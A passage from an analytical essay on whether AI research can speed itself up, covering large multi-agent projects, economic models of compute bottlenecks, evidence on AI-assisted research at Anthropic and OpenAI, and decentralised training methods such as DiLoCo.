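Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one giant test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC, an existing compiler known to work, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files. Different agents could then look for different bugs, and progress resumed.

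This is a small, clear case of what Trammell calls parallelisation technology. With the same number of agents, a better test raised the number that could do useful work from about one to 16. The test required a finished compiler to compare with, which a team building the first program of its kind would not have. The model also mattered, since earlier versions of Opus could not compile large projects.

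### A thousand agents re-prove Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. In August 2026, Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of his proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents needed 11 days and about six billion output tokens. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

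The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and other agents could see which of these were ready to prove. A researcher occasionally told the agents which parts were most urgent.

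Anthropic then repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, as Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. This team took 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing it. One agent led the other 999, and all used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. Unlike the workers in Wang and colleagues' managed teams, the 999 agents could learn from each other without going through the leader.

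The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in them, a one-sentence outline of the approach, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) proved in the first run. They also ran on a newer model. The ninefold speedup therefore has several possible causes besides the number of agents.

The larger team needed only a third as many tokens, about two billion, which accounts for a threefold speedup. The model, the lemmas and the outline are likely reasons for the lower count. The remaining factor of three came from writing faster, at about 70 million tokens an hour compared with 23 million. Yet with "dozens" of agents, the larger team was probably 10 to 40 times the size of the other, so many of its agents must have spent much of their time waiting, checking proofs or running more slowly.

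Ordinary computing problems can also limit a team. When Anthropic put all the agents on one shared machine, more than half of its 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Anthropic therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The two Fermat runs had a known proof to follow, but the Navier–Stokes problem, which Smith had raised against Naam's argument, had been open for about 90 years. It asks whether the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI explains how its agents proved that this can happen. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work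 on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens, and OpenAI's executives told reporters that it cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved. It used an unreleased model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

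Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. During the run, it switched to a further trained version of the model and shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents.

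There is a dispute over what else the model had to work from. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises a complaint by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. He and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and had entered their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was public, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

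OpenAI does not report how a smaller group, such as 100 agents, would have done with the same model, related solution and amount of time.

| Project | Agents | Time | Output tokens | Main starting material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | 140 million | Test suites, and later a working compiler |
| Fermat, first proof | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | A published proof, Prove2Me, occasional directions |
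| Fermat, second proof | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion | 60 statements, definitions, an outline, 47 proved lemmas |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | Versions of the problem, a related solution, ideas pooled between groups |

None of these projects isolates the effect of using more copies, because nobody ran the same project with the same model and starting material but a different number of copies.

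### Which tasks divide well

The projects that used many agents well consist of many pieces, and a program can check each piece without waiting for the whole. A proof in Lean is close to ideal for this, because once an agent has stated a lemma precisely, others can build on it before anyone has proved it, and they never need to read its proof. A game is much harder to divide, since one agent's change to the rules can affect everyone else's code, and no program can test whether the result is fun. The planning tasks in Kim and colleagues' study can hardly be divided.

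A task that is hard to divide among copies can become easier to divide, as work on the compiler did when Carlini found a way to test files separately. How well a problem divides therefore depends on both the problem and the available tools.

Trammell proposes testing larger and larger groups on the same problem. The test could use groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with the same model, starting material and hardware per agent. It would also need groups of the same total size split into small independent teams, since those did best in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The second Fermat project would suit this test well because its 60 statements allow partial scores for teams that don't finish.

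Such a test would need about two dozen runs at each group size to detect a five-point difference in average score, if scores vary as much between runs as they did for teams of ten on the network task. Two dozen runs like the 1,000-agent Fermat project would use roughly 50 billion output tokens, less than half of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. The result would still apply only to rewriting a known proof. To find out whether more agents help produce new ideas, a laboratory would have to give small and large groups a set of unsolved problems and count how many each group solves.

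## Evidence on whether more AI researchers speed up AI research

Agents working on a mathematical proof need chips mainly to think with, but AI researchers also need them for experiments, because without training a model it is hard to tell whether a new training method works. If a company had millions of AI researchers but no more chips, they would have far more ideas than they could test. Their rate of progress would depend on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

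### Thinking and experiments in one formula

Economists often use a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function to describe how two inputs combine. Davidson applied it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is labour, meaning all the thinking that people and AIs put into research. Each equals 1 today. The weight α reflects the importance of compute, and Davidson sets it at one half. The exponent ρ describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1 − ρ).

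If ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, so a lot of one can't fully make up for a shortage of the other. If ρ is positive, they are substitutes. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the simpler one that Davidson and Houlden used, in which the pace rises with the square root of labour when compute is fixed.

Suppose ρ is −0.2 and AI multiplies labour by ten while compute stays the same:

- Labour's term is 10^(−0.2), or 0.63. The term for compute is still 1.
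- With equal weights, the two average 0.815.
- Raising 0.815 to the power 1/ρ, which is −5, gives 2.8.

Ten times the labour therefore makes progress 2.8 times as fast. As labour grows further, its term shrinks towards zero and the average falls towards one half. Since 0.5^(−5) is 32, progress can never be more than 32 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers there are.

| Labour, with compute fixed | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
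|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| A million times | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no limit |

The value of ρ makes little difference for a tenfold increase in labour but a very large difference for a millionfold one. Epoch AI had suggested −0.4, based on an estimate for American manufacturing, and argued that at that value a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson understands that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

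A company at the ceiling would also slow down, because ideas get harder to find and it could no longer increase its research effort to compensate. If each tenfold improvement in software divides the pace by 3.2, as in an earlier example, a company that started at 32 times today's pace would be back to today's pace after three such improvements.

Davidson considers α, the weight on compute, less important than ρ, but the ceiling is very sensitive to α. With ρ at −0.2, an α of 0.3 would raise the ceiling to about 410, and an α of 0.7 would lower it to 6. By the usual economic reasoning, a company that spends more on experiments than on researchers has an α above 0.5.

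### Why the ceiling may be higher

Davidson thinks the manufacturing estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion could multiply labour by many powers of ten. Most also cover short periods, and studies of longer periods find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms eventually invent ways to make better use of whichever input is plentiful. A factory might need years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

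The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

Davidson's main technical point is that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The input that the sceptics treat as fixed would therefore grow during a software explosion.

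A sceptic can reply that experiments on models of a given ability become less valuable as the best models improve. The experiments that matter may be those close in size to the largest training runs, such as ones that each use 1% of a company's compute. Better software makes these experiments more informative but doesn't let the company run more of them.

Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress has not slowed. Companies also hired many more researchers in those years, which may have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments. But if the extra researchers made up for that loss, it would be evidence that labour can replace large experiments.

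Davidson also doubts the low ceilings themselves. Unlimited researchers could optimise every part of the training process, stop failing experiments early, and find ways to learn more from small ones. After discussing these possibilities with AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. These judgements are intuitions about a situation nobody has experienced, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably believe in a low ceiling.

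AI companies can improve their models in several ways, and some, such as building better tools around existing models, need few large experiments. Davidson thinks limited compute would prevent an intelligence explosion only if it held back all of these routes.

He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so he thinks compute is unlikely to block an explosion early on but could well do so later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Even within his range for ρ, the bottleneck makes a noticeable difference fairly early. A thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress 32-fold if ρ is 0, but only tenfold if it is −0.2.

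*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further than the sceptics he answers. It uses a model in which compute for experiments is the only input to software progress, so extra researchers add nothing. The paper's stated reasons for this assumption are that it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics.

### What AI companies chose to buy

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides an estimate for AI research itself, so manufacturing data matters less. The estimate uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

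The elasticity σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The estimate is based on how companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period, so companies should have used much more compute per employee if researchers and compute can easily replace each other, and barely more if each is useless without the other.

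Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. If labour and compute are weighted equally, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would raise research effort about 330-fold.

They then repeated the calculation with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

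The estimates differ because, relative to wages, compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive, as training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. If the input is measured as compute, they were switching from researchers to an input that was getting cheaper. If it is measured as near-frontier experiments, they spent a growing share on an input whose price was rising, which suggests they couldn't replace it with more researchers.

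| Data and method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Price of compute calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the pattern similar in every version. But in the last row, the estimate for raw compute falls below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. An elasticity of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about 325.

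The near-frontier estimate has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so it never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

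Whitfill and Wu also show that if σ is above 1, a software explosion is possible whenever r, the measure of returns to research, is above 1. If σ is below 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. They find this implausible. However, their condition concerns whether acceleration can continue forever. With a ceiling of 325, progress could still become extremely fast before it stopped accelerating.

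### Ideas that work only at scale

Whether small experiments can replace large ones depends partly on the kind of improvement researchers are looking for. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides improvements in AI algorithms into those that help at any scale and those that help only or mostly in large models. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reviewed the literature and tested several improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about a tenth of the full size.

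*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) measured how much more compute a small model would need to perform equally well without each improvement. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Those that depend on scale did nothing for the small model or made it slightly worse. Josephson puts the transformer in the scale-dependent group, and in large models it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50. He estimates that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of past gains. He concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so an explosion in AI capability on fixed hardware would be harder to achieve than it seems.

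Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times in small models and about 3,360 times at the scale of leading models in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the larger gain came from the transformer (352 times) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data (3.7 times).

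But an improvement that grows with scale may be visible in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM in networks with no more than about 30 million parameters. A researcher who saw that trend could have guessed that it would continue in larger models. This supports Davidson's view that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, at least for the most important advance of the period.

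Other improvements are easier to miss in small experiments. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a transformer uses while running. When Google introduced it in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models grew. Researchers could have predicted this by carefully calculating how much memory a larger model would need.

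Josephson answers Davidson's point about the past ten years by noting that a "small" experiment at a leading company is now very large by earlier standards. One per cent of a 10^26 FLOP training run is 10^24 FLOP, about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A company could run a hundred experiments of this size with the compute needed for one full run. Such experiments may be large enough to reveal most ideas that need scale, which would explain why progress has continued with fewer experiments at frontier scale. In that case, a shortage of compute might hold back a company with few chips long before it held back one of the leaders.

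Both studies cover only the first stage of training, and neither tested models close to the size of today's best. They also describe the ideas people happened to find, many of them while companies kept getting more chips. Researchers with plenty of time and few chips would probably look for different ideas.

### Anthropic's faster progress

All of these arguments rely on data from before AIs did much of the research. The first detailed evidence from companies where AIs do much of the research appeared in 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports what METR staff found after spending 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data.

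The doubling of Anthropic's pace mentioned earlier compares the period since October 2025 with March 2024 to October 2025, and covers well-specified tasks. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

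METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors.

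Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, and that part did not speed up, so software progress must be two to three times as fast. If software progress depends equally on labour and compute for experiments, labour must have increased by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Since ideas have also become harder to find, she thinks labour may have increased about tenfold.

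Her calculation assumes that ρ is 0. With more severe bottlenecks, the same speed-up would require more labour:

| Speed-up in software progress | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times the labour | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 3 times | 9 times the labour | 12 times | 22 times |

Anthropic employees informally say that they get about 12 times as much done with AI. That matches the middle column, but such impressions are too rough to distinguish between the columns. A doubling of the overall pace is too small to show where the ceiling is, because even the lowest ceiling in the table, 5.7 times for software progress, would allow it.

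The finding is also better evidence about the effect of making researchers faster than about the effect of adding more of them. Cotra compares the speed-up to each employee living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up no matter how many people it hired.

Compute for experiments may also deserve some of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. In his formula, software progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, labour gets 55% of the credit. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

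Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from what a sensible company would do, rather than observing it. Anthropic certainly had more chips to allocate. Its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But steady growth in compute can't explain why progress became faster. For compute to be the explanation, the amount used for experiments must have started growing faster than before. Extra chips for experiments may also have been hard to get, since the company needed chips for training and for its customers. In that case, AI would deserve more of the credit for the faster progress.

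METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration covers only the next year, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Davidson and the sceptics also disagree about what happens when labour grows but hardware does not, which can't be settled by looking at a company that keeps adding chips. METR's assessment is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research considerably, but weak evidence about how far the speed-up could go without more hardware.

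### Tokens and experiments at OpenAI

Naam cites OpenAI figures of 124 times as many tokens per researcher but only 1.6 times as many experiments. That works out to about 25% more experiments for each tenfold increase in tokens.

But a 124-fold increase in tokens does not mean that labour increased 124-fold. If AI had previously done work worth 1% of what the researchers did, and that work then grew 124-fold, total labour would have only a little more than doubled. Agents may also use many tokens on tasks that save researchers little time, such as repeatedly checking the same code.

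OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, and that agents can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to increase by less than its measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

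By one of these measures, agents work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher works. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objects that this counts how long agents run, not what they achieve. Even if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times the human labour alone. With ρ at −0.2 and no extra compute, progress would then be about 1.9 times as fast.

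The number of experiments may have risen only slightly because chips are scarce, because researchers are running larger experiments, or because they are choosing experiments more carefully. If they are choosing more carefully, progress could speed up a lot without many more experiments. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to measure research progress by token use, but it doesn't show that extra AI labour is nearly useless.

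### Getting more from each experiment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or improving a small language model, and kept them unpublished so no model could have seen them. The model under test decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

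Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts worked with the same AI programmer and compute limits. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt.

Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). To reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours of chip time, the model would typically need about 17 hours. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Efficiency among leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

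This is the clearest evidence for Davidson's claim that better researchers can get more out of the same chips. In the CES formula, this kind of efficiency works like more compute, so it raises the ceiling as well as the pace. If AI researchers were 2.3 times as efficient in real research, a ceiling of 32 would become about 74.

More thinking seems to help too. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran instead of waiting for the results. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have improved. In another test, they asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. The best models had closed about half the gap between repeating the previous result and the most accurate prediction that random variation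 allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

Other results give less support for rapid acceleration. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and this rate shows no sign of increasing. The models have become much faster at matching expert results, but they have not surpassed those results at the same rate.

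None of the 540 final solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Most adjusted or combined known methods. The experts did not invent anything either, so this doesn't show that models are less creative than people. But the test provides no evidence about the kind of idea that produced the largest gains in the past.

A program could also score each solution to these tasks quickly and reliably, whereas in real research people often have to work out for themselves how to measure success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

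TasteVal also uses too little compute to test ideas that need scale. One H100 can perform at most about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP in 40 hours, roughly a millionth of the compute used in the largest training runs. Each attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so the benchmark measures how well a single AI does serial research, not what a thousand copies could do with a thousand chips.

### What would settle the matter

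AI companies already have some of the missing evidence. Whitfill and Wu's estimates suffer most from the lack of data on research compute, and Tadepalli had to guess how much research compute Anthropic added. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how it allocates its compute and what share of its research is done by AI. If several companies published both figures regularly, economists could estimate the elasticity from reported data. OpenAI could make its figures much more informative by reporting how much compute its experiments use as well as how many it runs.

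Observation alone can't fully separate the effects of labour and compute, because companies tend to increase both at once. Whitfill and Wu therefore plan randomised trials. For example, a company could randomly choose some research teams to get extra agents and others to get extra chips for experiments, then compare their progress.

Trammell's proposal to set growing numbers of agents to work on one training-efficiency problem could go much further, since no company could suddenly multiply its human staff by a hundred. But if only the number of agents changes, the gains could stop either because the agents run out of chips or because they reach the parallelisation ceiling. Testing four groups on the same problem would separate these explanations:

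| | 10 chips for experiments | 1,000 chips for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents | Starting point | Effect of compute alone |
| 1,000 agents | Effect of labour alone | Effect of both |

If 1,000 agents do little better than ten when they share ten chips, but much better when they share 1,000 chips, compute is the bottleneck. If they do little better in both cases, the agents are failing to divide up the work. The increase in labour has to be large to distinguish between values of ρ. According to the CES formula, ten times the labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast if ρ is 0, a difference that chance could easily hide. With a hundred times the labour, progress is 3.9 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 10 times as fast if ρ is 0.

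NanoGPT, the small model in Trammell's proposal, takes little compute to train, but a test on it could easily miss improvements that only help large models. The researchers running the test could retest the best methods from each group with 100 and 10,000 times as much compute. If the methods still work, AI researchers can learn much of what they need from small experiments, and a chip shortage will hold them back less than the sceptics expect. If most of the gains disappear, extra researchers will help much less without the chips to test their ideas at full size.

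## Whether scattered computers can work as one machine

A developer without enough chips for a full-size test could look for more in other data centres, or even in people's homes. Running copies of a finished model on scattered machines is fairly easy, because separate copies only need to exchange text. Training a single model on them is much harder, because no machine can start on a new batch of examples until it has the updated weights from the last one. A large run has hundreds of thousands of these steps, so even short delays add up.

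### Four ways to divide a training run

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to divide training among chips. The methods differ mainly in what the chips must send each other and how often.

| Method | How the chips share the work | What they exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes different examples | Gradients, which give the direction and size of the change needed in every weight | Once per step |
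| Pipeline parallelism | Each group holds different layers of the model | The output of one group's last layer | Whenever data passes from one group to the next |
| Tensor parallelism | Several chips split the calculations inside each layer | Partial results | After every one or two large multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Each chip holds different "experts", parts of a layer that process only some of the tokens | Intermediate results, to and from the experts | In every layer that has experts |

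Developers usually combine several methods of dividing the work. Falcon-180B, for example, was trained on 4,096 chips, with the work divided 64 ways by data, eight ways by layers and eight ways within layers.

Tensor parallelism works only between chips that are very close together. A model with 120 layers might need 480 exchanges per step. If each exchange takes nine microseconds, as it might inside a data centre, the exchanges add about four milliseconds to the step. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, so 480 exchanges over that distance would add 11.5 seconds. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, so distant sites mostly divide the work by data and use the other methods within each site.

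However, that one exchange is huge. A model with 100 billion parameters has 100 billion gradients, which take up 200 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. Sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 27 minutes. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which is two trillion tokens for this model. With four million tokens in each batch, training takes 500,000 steps, and just sending the gradients once per step would take about 25 years.

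Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical home upload speeds at about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years.

### Bandwidth, latency and useful batch size

Bandwidth, latency and the useful size of a batch limit how far a developer can spread out a training run. Bandwidth is how much data a connection carries per second, and latency is how long a signal takes to arrive. With larger batches, training takes fewer steps, so the computers exchange data less often. But each batch is only used to estimate which way to adjust the weights. Once that estimate is fairly accurate, adding more examples improves it very little, and the developer would do better to take another step. Researchers call this point the critical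 batch size, and it determines how much of a training run is serial.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that developers could not efficiently train with more than about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, even inside a data centre. Beyond that, moving data would take longer than the arithmetic. Developers could go further by wasting some of their chips' time, but only up to a "latency wall" at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP:

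largest model = (training time × batch size) / (80 × layers × delay per exchange)

The factor of 80 is 20 training tokens per parameter multiplied by four exchanges per layer in each step. With three months of training, batches of four million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of nine microseconds per exchange, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters.

These limits depend heavily on the critical batch size, which nobody knew well. A study published just before Epoch AI's found that the useful batch size grows faster with training data than Epoch AI assumed. Using that result raised the limit on efficient training from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

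A newer estimate suggests that distance is not much of an obstacle for a rich company. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in 100 days, using 3.7 million chips at 23 sites in the eastern United States connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

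Extrapolating from recent research, Epoch AI estimates that the useful batch size for this run is 1.1 billion tokens. The run would then take 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. An exchange between the sites would take about 0.22 seconds, so the run would be less than 5% slower than at a single site. With batches of four million tokens, the same run would need 500 million steps of 17 milliseconds each, which is too short for a signal to cross the network.

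The connections would have to carry six petabits (six million gigabits) per second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. But it assumes that developers can already coordinate the chips within each site at this scale, which it identified as the hard part in a 2024 study.

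Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large site when they can get enough electricity for it, because one site is simpler to run.

### DiLoCo: synchronising less often

Sites without expensive fibre between them have to send much less data. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed how they could do this. DiLoCo stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. It adapts an older technique, federated learning, in which separate workers train on their own data and combine their results from time to time. It works as follows:

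1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for many steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how much every weight has changed since the start of the round, and sends these changes.
4. The program averages the changes from all the sites and uses the average to make one update to the shared model.
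5. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model and starts again.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and four sites change it to 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58. The average change is +0.05, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.55. DiLoCo also takes account of earlier rounds, so if the weight has been rising, the update moves it further. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked much better than simple averaging.

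In the earlier example, ordinary training sent 200 GB at every step. If the sites synchronise every 500 steps and shorten each value to four bits, each site sends 50 GB per round, which takes 400 seconds at one gigabit per second, or an average of 0.8 seconds per step. Over 500,000 steps, sending takes less than five days instead of 25 years, although receiving the updates could double this.

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight workers on models of up to 400 million parameters. A 150-million-parameter model trained this way reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and number of steps. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Running eight times as many steps in series on one worker lowered perplexity further, to 14.72, but took eight times as long.

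*OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an independent replication, reports almost the same result as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. A shorter run was less favourable than the original study, as eight workers did significantly worse and four were a more efficient choice.

### How the penalty changes with scale

The copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in models of different sizes that synchronised every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher the models' prediction error was than with ordinary training.

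| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

DiLoCo's disadvantage compared with ordinary training grows with the number of copies of the model but shrinks as models get bigger. From this trend, Charles and colleagues predicted that DiLoCo with two copies would beat ordinary training above a few billion parameters, and they confirmed this with models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

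Small differences in prediction error can correspond to a lot of compute. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times the compute of a centralised one. This is a very long extrapolation from eight copies, but it suggests that thousands of small participants would be much less efficient than a few large ones.

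The copies are at least easier to combine than the separately fine-tuned workers that devrandom imagined. They all train for the same objective on different parts of the same data, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out, and they return to shared weights after every round.

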